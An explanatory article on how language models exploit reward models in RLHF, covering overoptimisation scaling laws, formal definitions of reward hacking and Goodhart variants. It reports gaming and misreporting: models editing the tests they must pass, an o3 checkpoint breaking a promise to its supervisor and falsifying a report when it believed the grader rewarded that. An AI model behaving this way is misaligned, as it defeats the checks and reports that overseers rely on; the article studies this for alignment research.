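# How language models exploit reward models trained on human feedback

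## Reward models and what counts as exploiting one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to give answers that people like. People compare answers, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will pick. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and the language model then trains to give answers that score well. Developers use a reward model because human judgement is slow, and a training run produces far more answers than anyone could pay people to read.

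A reward model's score stands in for the answer quality developers want, but it tracks that quality only most of the time. Because training raises the score, a language model can learn ways to increase it that leave the answer no better, or make it worse. This is usually called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists several near-synonyms, including reward gaming, reward overoptimisation and specification gaming. Researchers call the language model in training the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, and the gold reward is whatever better measure an experimenter checks it against, such as fresh human ratings or a larger reward model.

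### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the best-known version of the recipe. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. The reward model was a six-billion-parameter language model with its final layer, which picks the next word, replaced by one that outputs a number.

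Labelers compare answers instead of marking them out of ten because people use marks inconsistently: one person's seven is another's five. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, gives this inconsistency as the reason for pairwise comparison. But comparisons are not scores, and turning one into the other takes an assumption about how they relate. The common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as simple and widely used. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for the prompt $x$, where $r$ is the reward model's score:

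$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose the two answers score 2.0 and 1.0. The difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that people will pick the first answer 73% of the time.

Training adjusts the network to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labeler's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler picked the first answer and 1.31 if the labeler picked the second, which leads to a stronger correction. If 73 of every 100 labelers pick the first answer, a gap of about 1.0 between the two answers' scores minimises the total loss.

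The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give a prediction of 73%. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt, without changing the scores for other prompts, would leave the loss the same. A score on its own therefore carries no information, and neither does a comparison between scores for different prompts. InstructGPT's developers had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting all the scores so that the labelers' demonstration answers averaged zero.

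The loss also leaves scores free in a second way, which matters more for exploitation. The loss has one term for each recorded pair, so an answer that labelers never compared with anything appears in no term. For example, no human choice fixes the score of a page of repeated semicolons relative to a sensible answer. Whether the page scores −5 or +5 depends on how the network generalises from the text that labelers did compare.

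Reward models usually generalise decently. The InstructGPT paper reports that its reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of held-out labelers 69.6% of the time. Two labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would. But those figures are for answers much like the training answers, most of which came from policies that had not yet trained against any reward model. Training against one changes the text a policy writes. Developers can collect comparisons on the new text and retrain the reward model, and the InstructGPT team did some of this, but the comparisons always come from an earlier version of the policy than the one being trained.

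### Training a policy against the score

InstructGPT was trained with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. If the answer scores above the estimate, the update makes its tokens (the word fragments a model writes in) more probable. If it scores below, the update makes them less probable. PPO also clips each update so that one batch of answers cannot change the probabilities very much.

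Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value function. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm takes each answer's score, subtracts the group average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.0 get pushes of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, and so do four answers with scores of 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99. In the standard form of the algorithm, a tiny reward model error in a nearly tied group can therefore push the policy as hard as a large difference in quality would.

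Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score would not change which answer is chosen. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) builds on this point, arguing that a reward model used for selection by sampling needs to rank answers correctly but does not need to give calibrated probabilities.

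With nothing to restrain it, PPO or GRPO pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including text unlike anything the labelers judged. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The second term is the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of a probability ratio over answers from the trained policy. The ratio is the probability the trained policy gives an answer divided by the probability the starting policy gives it. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and grows as the trained policy favours answers the starting one would rarely have written. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The InstructGPT paper describes the penalty as a way to mitigate overoptimisation, the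 stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls.

The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers were equally likely at the start and again have scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ gives the first answer 73% and the second 27%, which is the split the Bradley–Terry model predicts among labelers. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to one. Real training runs generally stop short of this optimum, but the calculation, including the penalty, is the same whether the one-point gap reflects a better answer or a mistake in the reward model.

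### Judges and rubrics

Many developers now replace the reward model with an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers because a prompt or further training has set it to do so. Often the judge works from a rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define a rubric as a structured set of criteria and write the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each:

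$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here $c_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ its weight and $s$ the score the answer earns on it. A rubric for a medical question might give five points for naming the right drug, three for mentioning a dangerous interaction and two for plain language. An answer that omits only the interaction gets seven out of ten, and anyone reading the rubric scores can see why it lost three points, which they couldn't see from the single number a reward model returns.

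With either grader, the policy trains to raise a number that stands in for quality, using the same algorithms, such as GRPO and PPO, which both recur in Shan and Shao's table of methods. The graders differ in where their errors come from. A reward model learns its standards from comparisons, so its errors come mostly from sampling, labeling and generalisation. An LLM judge's standards come from its prompt and its own training. Shan and Shao note that a rubric's wording, formatting and even output format can shift the scores, and Wang and colleagues point out that an AI judge has its own blind spots and linguistic biases.

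A rubric makes a missing criterion easier to notice because the criteria are written down. But a grader still has to decide whether the answer meets a criterion such as "mentions a dangerous interaction". The grader can be an LLM judge, a reward model or a verifier, which is a program such as a unit test that checks the output mechanically.

### When a proxy counts as hacked

Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as optimisation that shifts probability towards outputs with a high proxy reward while degrading the true objective. This captures the idea, but almost any proxy will disagree with the true objective somewhere, and the definition leaves open which disagreements count. It also leaves open what baseline to measure the degradation against.

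The strictest answer comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, who offered the first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward of a policy and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

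A proxy and a true reward are a hackable pair if some change of policy increases the proxy reward and decreases the true reward. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because no switch from one set of rooms to another raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, the pair is hackable. Cleaning just the attic then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0), but its true reward is lower (1 against 2).

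The robot has eight possible policies, all deterministic. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the set includes all stochastic policies, which choose actions by probability, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. A language model is a stochastic policy, but a network of fixed size cannot represent every policy in the theorem's set, so the proof does not strictly apply. Even so, a learned reward model seems unlikely to be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". They also stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked, because the definition covers every policy in the set, including those that training never reaches.

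Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that picks out actual failures. They begin from a base policy, which in RLHF is the model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy at all only if it correlates positively with the true reward on the base policy's own behaviour. This rules out silly cases, such as maximising the negative of the true reward, where things go badly but nobody would say that a proxy had been hacked. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did:

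$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

where $R$ is the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this version and calls it less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on a language model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger, more robust one to stand in for the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training on the proxy with no penalty lowered the score to 9.16, a clear case of hacking, while training with a well-chosen KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The larger model was also learned, and the researchers chose not to train a policy directly on it because they found that it too could be hacked with enough optimization.

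A less clear-cut case shows the differences between the definitions better. Reward models often score longer answers higher, and some users do prefer them. In this example, 60% of users like detail, 40% like brevity, and training makes answers longer in stages. The figures below are invented, and the true reward is the average satisfaction of all users.

| Policy | Words per answer | Proxy reward | Users who like detail | Users who like brevity | All users |
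|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 200 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Early | 350 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Middle | 700 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Late | 1,500 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |

Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, this pair of rewards is hackable because moving from the early policy to the middle one raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The definition applies to the rewards themselves, so the pair would still be hackable even if the developers stopped at 350 words and everyone was pleased.

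Only the late policy is hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, assuming that length and satisfaction are correlated among the base policy's answers. The middle policy isn't, because its user satisfaction of 5.1 is still above the base policy's 5.0. Yet its last 350 words lowered average satisfaction while adding a full point of proxy reward. Laidlaw and colleagues accept such results deliberately, arguing that mediocre output need not count as hacking and that a definition needs a threshold somewhere. Their definition is reasonable for deciding whether a training run did more harm than good, but less useful for deciding whether the padding was an exploit.

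Both definitions take the true reward as given, without settling whose satisfaction it measures. If it measures the satisfaction of users who like brevity, the early policy already scores below the base (4.5 against 5.0) and counts as hacking. A dispute about whether long answers are an exploit can therefore be a dispute about which users to please.

An exploit is a pattern of output that raises the proxy reward without a matching gain in the quality that reward is meant to measure. This definition applies to individual patterns rather than to a whole policy or a pair of rewards. The extra detail in the early policy is therefore at least partly legitimate, while the padding in the middle policy is an exploit, even though that policy as a whole is still better than its starting point.

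### Errors, exploits, rater mistakes and reward-seeking

A reward model that scores a page of semicolons above a correct answer is wrong, even if no policy ever writes such a page. Exploitation begins when a policy produces the high-scoring pattern and training makes it more common. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes this sequence, in which the reward model only approximates the true reward and the policy then maximises its score by producing the features that the reward model uses as stand-ins for quality. An audit can find many errors that no policy would ever exploit. One small error can still do a lot of damage if it affects every answer a policy writes.

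Sometimes the reward model predicts the labelers perfectly, but the labelers are wrong. Suppose they pick a confident false answer over a hesitant true one because they do not have time to check. A good reward model will learn to favor confident answers. More comparisons from the same labelers will not fix this, though they might well fix the semicolon error. An experiment also cannot detect the problem if its gold reward is more ratings from the same sort of people.

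The InstructGPT paper acknowledges this weakness. Its labelers had not written most of the prompts, so they could misjudge what the user wanted. They were also told to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what the developers really cared about. A reward model that reproduced the training labels faithfully would therefore have put helpfulness first, contrary to the developers' priorities.

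Reward-seeking is a separate concept because it concerns what the policy represents about its own grading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint paper by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes an older, narrower usage, in which a classic reward-seeker wants high reward on the current episode. The newer definition also covers graders in tests and monitors in deployment.

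Most exploitation of reward models doesn't require a model to seek reward. Training that rewards long answers will produce long answers whether or not the model has any concept of a reward model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of a coding model that always skips difficult tests out of narrow habit, and so hacks its reward without seeking it. Conversely, a reward-seeker whose grader rewards good work will do good work, which makes it very hard to spot.

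Højmark and colleagues get around this by changing what the model believes. They fine-tune it on thousands of synthetic documents (memos, news stories, textbook pages) written as if some fact were true, for example that the grader rewards one style of Python code. One belief alone would prove little, because the model might infer that users like that style too and adopt it for their sake. So the documents set the grader against somebody else. In one copy of the model the grader prefers style $f$ and the users prefer the opposite; in a second copy the preferences are swapped. The measure is the difference between the two copies in how often style $f$ appears:

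$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users want not-}f) - R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{users want } f)$$

A positive gap means the behaviour follows the grader. The researchers ran this test on checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to widen as training went on, while gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed fairly flat.

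Their most striking test concerns honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to finish its coding task. When the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents said the reverse, it did so 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, and the documents did not teach it to lie. A second test, in which the model can falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

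Training that rewards cheating also widens the gap. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on coding tasks until it learned to edit the tests it was supposed to pass. On short Python tasks, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Similar training raised the gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 points to 15.

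This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but not yet evidence about reward models in ordinary chat. The rise during training comes from one run of one model family, and the measurements come mostly from short, fairly simple programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a model may attend to its grader in one setting and not in another.

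### Kinds of exploit

Exploits differ in which feature of the text raises the score. A surface-form exploit uses a feature that a program could count without understanding the text, such as length, bullet points or a favoured word. A meaning-level exploit uses what the text says, for instance by agreeing with the user, sounding more certain than the evidence allows or inventing a justification. In both cases, the answer is still in ordinary language. A non-semantic exploit is text whose meaning to a reader, if any, can't explain its score, such as a jumble of tokens that a search procedure assembled to score well.

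Wang and colleagues sort exploits by what they act on, from features of the output up to the tests and tools of the training environment. They put wordiness and flattery together at the lowest level, but separating the two is useful in practice because a word count will catch wordiness and miss flattery. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) instead distinguishes mainly between readable and unreadable text, and holds that the reward hacking seen in earlier work "primarily operates within the semantic space". No definition can settle whether readable and unreadable exploits work through different mechanisms or only look different to a person.

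## How optimisation turns reward errors into exploits

The harder a developer optimises against a reward model, the more often the resulting answers can exploit its rare errors. Suppose that one in every thousand answers from the starting policy has a quirk that earns five undeserved points, and that the answers otherwise score about the same. Someone who samples a single answer will almost never see the quirk. Best-of-1,000 sampling keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, so it selects one with the quirk whenever at least one appears, which happens 63% of the time. Under reinforcement learning, the best policy for the penalised objective multiplies the quirk's odds by $e^{5/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With the same reward model, the quirk therefore goes from 0.1% of answers to about 13% at $\beta = 1$, and to about 96% at $\beta = 0.5$.

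A reward model's scores reflect real differences in quality as well as errors of varying size, so optimisation normally improves answers for a while before it makes them worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how long the improvement lasts, and much of the later work builds on their curves.

### The rise and fall of gold reward

Measuring this directly is difficult because tracking true quality throughout a training run takes a huge number of human ratings. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model, the six-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking whichever answer it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models of between three million and three billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised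 a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

In this design, every disagreement between the proxy and gold reward models counts as an error by the proxy. The design also leaves out human labelers' mistakes, and Gao and colleagues name this omission as the main limitation of their work.

With both methods the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. The curves follow simple formulas once distance is measured as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

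$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curves, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. A larger $\alpha$ means faster gains, and a larger $\beta$ makes them diminish sooner.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples. This example uses invented values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$.

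| Samples | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.0 | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta = 2.5$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Six samples per prompt give almost two-thirds of the maximum gain. It would take 200 billion samples per prompt to lose the whole gain, so with these numbers, too much best-of-n mostly wastes computing in practice.

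Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. Its formula peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ (also invented), it peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and reaches zero at about 148. In the experiments, reinforcement learning also needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse, so a KL figure from one method is a poor guide to the other. The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward.

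The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using data on up to 1,000 samples, before they ran the experiment with 60,000, and it predicted the results of that experiment well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right near that point, but they adopted it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

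These curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are less regular. In one example from the paper, a proxy with 12 million parameters chose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, and it raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole. The gold model, which is itself only a reward model, scored that answer at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

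### What moved the peak

Larger proxies withstood optimisation better. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, and only $\beta$ fell as they grew. Because $\beta$ appears in an exponent, a small fall in it moves the peak a long way. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to about 106.

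One pass through four times as many comparisons also raised the gold score substantially, but four passes through the original data left it unchanged. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference when they compared policies of 1.2 billion and six billion parameters. The larger policy gave better answers to begin with and so gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. This is surprising, because a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's flaws sooner. The evidence is limited, though, because they compared only two sizes, both small by current standards.

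Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the policy followed the same curve of gold reward against KL but stopped moving sooner, at the point where the penalty cancelled any further gain in proxy reward, so they compare the penalty to early stopping. This is probably because the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, not on whether the move improved its answers. At a given KL, the runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward with no measurable improvement in gold reward, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

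Stopping early still helps a lot, as Laidlaw and colleagues' results with a well-chosen penalty show. But choosing the penalty well requires knowing roughly where the true reward peaks, which cannot be determined from the proxy reward.

Developers can instead collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model during the run. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, splitting a run into $k$ equal rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward. For the invented run above, using four rounds and stopping at the old peak would raise the gain from about 1.8 to 4.3. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

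### Four ways a proxy can come apart from its goal

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only some of these can explain why gold reward falls, rather than just rising less than expected.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest and also the hardest to avoid. If a proxy equals the gold reward plus random noise, then choosing a high score means choosing partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. Suppose that both are normally distributed with an average of zero, and that gold reward has a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1. The expected gold reward of an answer with proxy score $u$ is then

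$$u \times \frac{4}{4+1} = 0.8u.$$

An answer that scores 5 on the proxy has an expected gold reward of 4, and one that scores 10 has an expected gold reward of 8. The proxy overestimates the second answer by 2 instead of 1, but the second answer is still much better, so picking the highest score is still right.

Gold reward keeps rising here because large errors are rare. An answer could reach a score of 10 with a gold reward of 8 and noise of 2, or with a gold reward of 0 and noise of 10. Noise of 10 is ten standard deviations from the average, which makes the second combination about $10^{17}$ times less likely than the first. An answer with a very high score is therefore most likely to have high real quality too. This argument holds only if the noise is independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value shrinks at least exponentially. Gao and colleagues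 prove the formula for normal noise. Since their gold reward did fall, they conclude that some other kind of error must have been present.

They mainly suspect extremal Goodhart, in which very high scores occur in conditions unlike those where the proxy was accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. A reward model faces such conditions when it scores answers unlike any that labelers compared. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and a policy can keep lengthening its answers well after this stops improving them. The reward model's error then grows as the answers get longer, instead of varying randomly around the right score.

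Gao and colleagues use two constants in their formulas, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They attribute the gap between $\alpha$ and the slope of the proxy reward to regressional Goodhart, and most of $\beta$ to extremal Goodhart. This interpretation is reasonable, but the experiment did not vary the two mechanisms separately.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, even though padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant limit the term to cases where someone intervenes to change the feature. By that definition, best-of-n shouldn't cause it, because it only selects among answers the starting policy wrote, but reinforcement learning can, because it can train the policy to pad its answers. Gao and colleagues also apply the term to selection, and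 expect the effect on their curves to look like that of regressional Goodhart.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with its own goal that acts on the measure. The standard example, which may not be true, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Gao and colleagues judged in 2022 that their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that their scaling laws might break down for models capable of them. Setting those strategies aside looks less safe now, given Højmark and colleagues' evidence that a checkpoint of o3 changed its behaviour according to what it believed its grader rewarded.

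### When errors have heavy tails

The argument for regressional Goodhart fails if enormous errors are more common than it assumes. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Incomes and earthquake damage are examples. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty then offers no guarantee. If the proxy reward of the starting policy's answers is heavy-tailed and has a finite average, there are policies with an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the starting policy as close to zero as you like.

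The proof constructs such a policy. It behaves exactly like the starting policy nearly all the time, and occasionally gives an answer whose score exceeds some huge threshold $t$. If it does so with probability $10/t$, the average proxy reward rises by about 10 or more. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{10}{t} \log\left(\frac{10/t}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right),$$

where $P$ is the probability under the starting policy. Let $t$ be 10,000, so that the policy gives one of these answers once in a thousand times. If the tail shrinks as $1/t^3$, the starting policy exceeds the threshold once in a trillion times, and the cost is only about 0.02. Raising $t$ to a million lowers it to about 0.0003. If the tail shrinks as $e^{-t}$ instead, the cost is about 10 and stays there however large $t$ becomes.

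Such a policy gains nothing in quality if true quality is light-tailed, because its answers are almost always the ones the starting policy would have given. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although the policy is no worse than at the start. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found a worse outcome in a similar model, where proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

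The theorem's assumptions fit language models fairly well. Writing a token predictably adds it to the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. The heavy-tailed result also doesn't require error and quality to be independent. But the result proves only that these policies exist. Kwa and colleagues point out that many other policies also do well on the penalised objective, and that training may well find one of those instead. A developer can rule out the problem by capping the reward, though a cap distorts the objective when large differences in reward reflect real differences in outcome, as they do for a trading system's profits.

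They also proved that if error and quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty towards zero makes the expected quality of the optimal policy grow without limit.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

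Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The sequences they found had modest scores, and Llama would almost never write them. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Choosing the best of about 1.7 million Llama samples would produce the same KL divergence. This is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. It also suggests why a KL penalty may deter a policy from writing optimised gibberish but do little to prevent exploits written in fluent prose.

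### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the reassuring theorem seems to rule out the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the decline occurs because error and quality are not independent. In their view, text that earns a large undeserved score tends to have features people dislike.

Their example shows that even a slight dependence between error and quality can break the guarantee. Quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores answers exactly, except for mediocre ones (quality between −1 and 1), where it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. An outstanding answer can score above 10 only if its quality is more than ten standard deviations above average. A mediocre answer needs an error of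 about five standard deviations, which is far more likely, so almost all answers that score above 10 are mediocre.

Not every kind of dependence does this. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the case where goal and error are jointly normal and correlated. If the goal has variance $a$, the error variance $b$, and their covariance is $c$, the expected goal at a high proxy threshold $m$ is about

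$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m.$$

With $a = 4$ and $b = 1$ as before, the fraction is 0.8 when $c = 0$, about 0.71 when $c = 1$ and 1 when $c = -1$. Whenever the goal varies more than the error, the fraction is positive and the goal keeps rising. A fixed slope can't produce a curve that rises and then falls, so the relation between error and quality must change as scores go up, as extremal Goodhart describes.

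Majka and El-Mhamdi also give a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. In this example, optimising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum instead of back to its average. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the tail's thickness alone is not enough to predict the damage.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty in reverse. With $\beta$ again standing for the strength of the penalty, any policy then implies a reward, up to a constant for each prompt:

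$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

DPO puts this implied reward into the usual loss on human comparisons and trains the policy directly. The policy doesn't generate answers for a reward model to score during training, so one might expect DPO to avoid overoptimisation.

Overoptimisation also occurs when a policy is trained directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tested seven strengths of KL penalty and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. As the policies moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. Many runs did best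 after only a quarter of the training data.

The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well, so the result is stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than it is for the formula's logarithmic term.

The hump recurs across alignment methods and model sizes, but its size varies a good deal, even though Wang and colleagues describe overoptimisation as remarkably consistent. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that policy size hardly mattered. The results may differ because in DPO a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model.

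Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, where one labeler prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. The DPO loss is lowest when the implied rewards of A and B are equal. If the starting policy gave A and B equal probability, a policy that gives each of them 50% minimises the loss, and so does one that gives them 0.5% each and C 99%. The comparisons also leave an ordinary reward model free to misjudge C, but that error matters only once a policy produces C and receives a high score for it.

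The researchers tested this with a small network choosing paths through a tree, where they could track the probability of every path. After training on a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto paths that were not in the data. Some of this may be better described as overfitting than as exploiting a reward, and the researchers say that reward hacking is not well defined for these methods.

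### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found a tidy relation between overoptimisation and the size of the proxy but not one for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, supply the missing relation. In their account, the achievable gain in gold reward grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)},$$

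where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. This keeps the earlier finding that gold reward at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence, and adds a ceiling set by the data.

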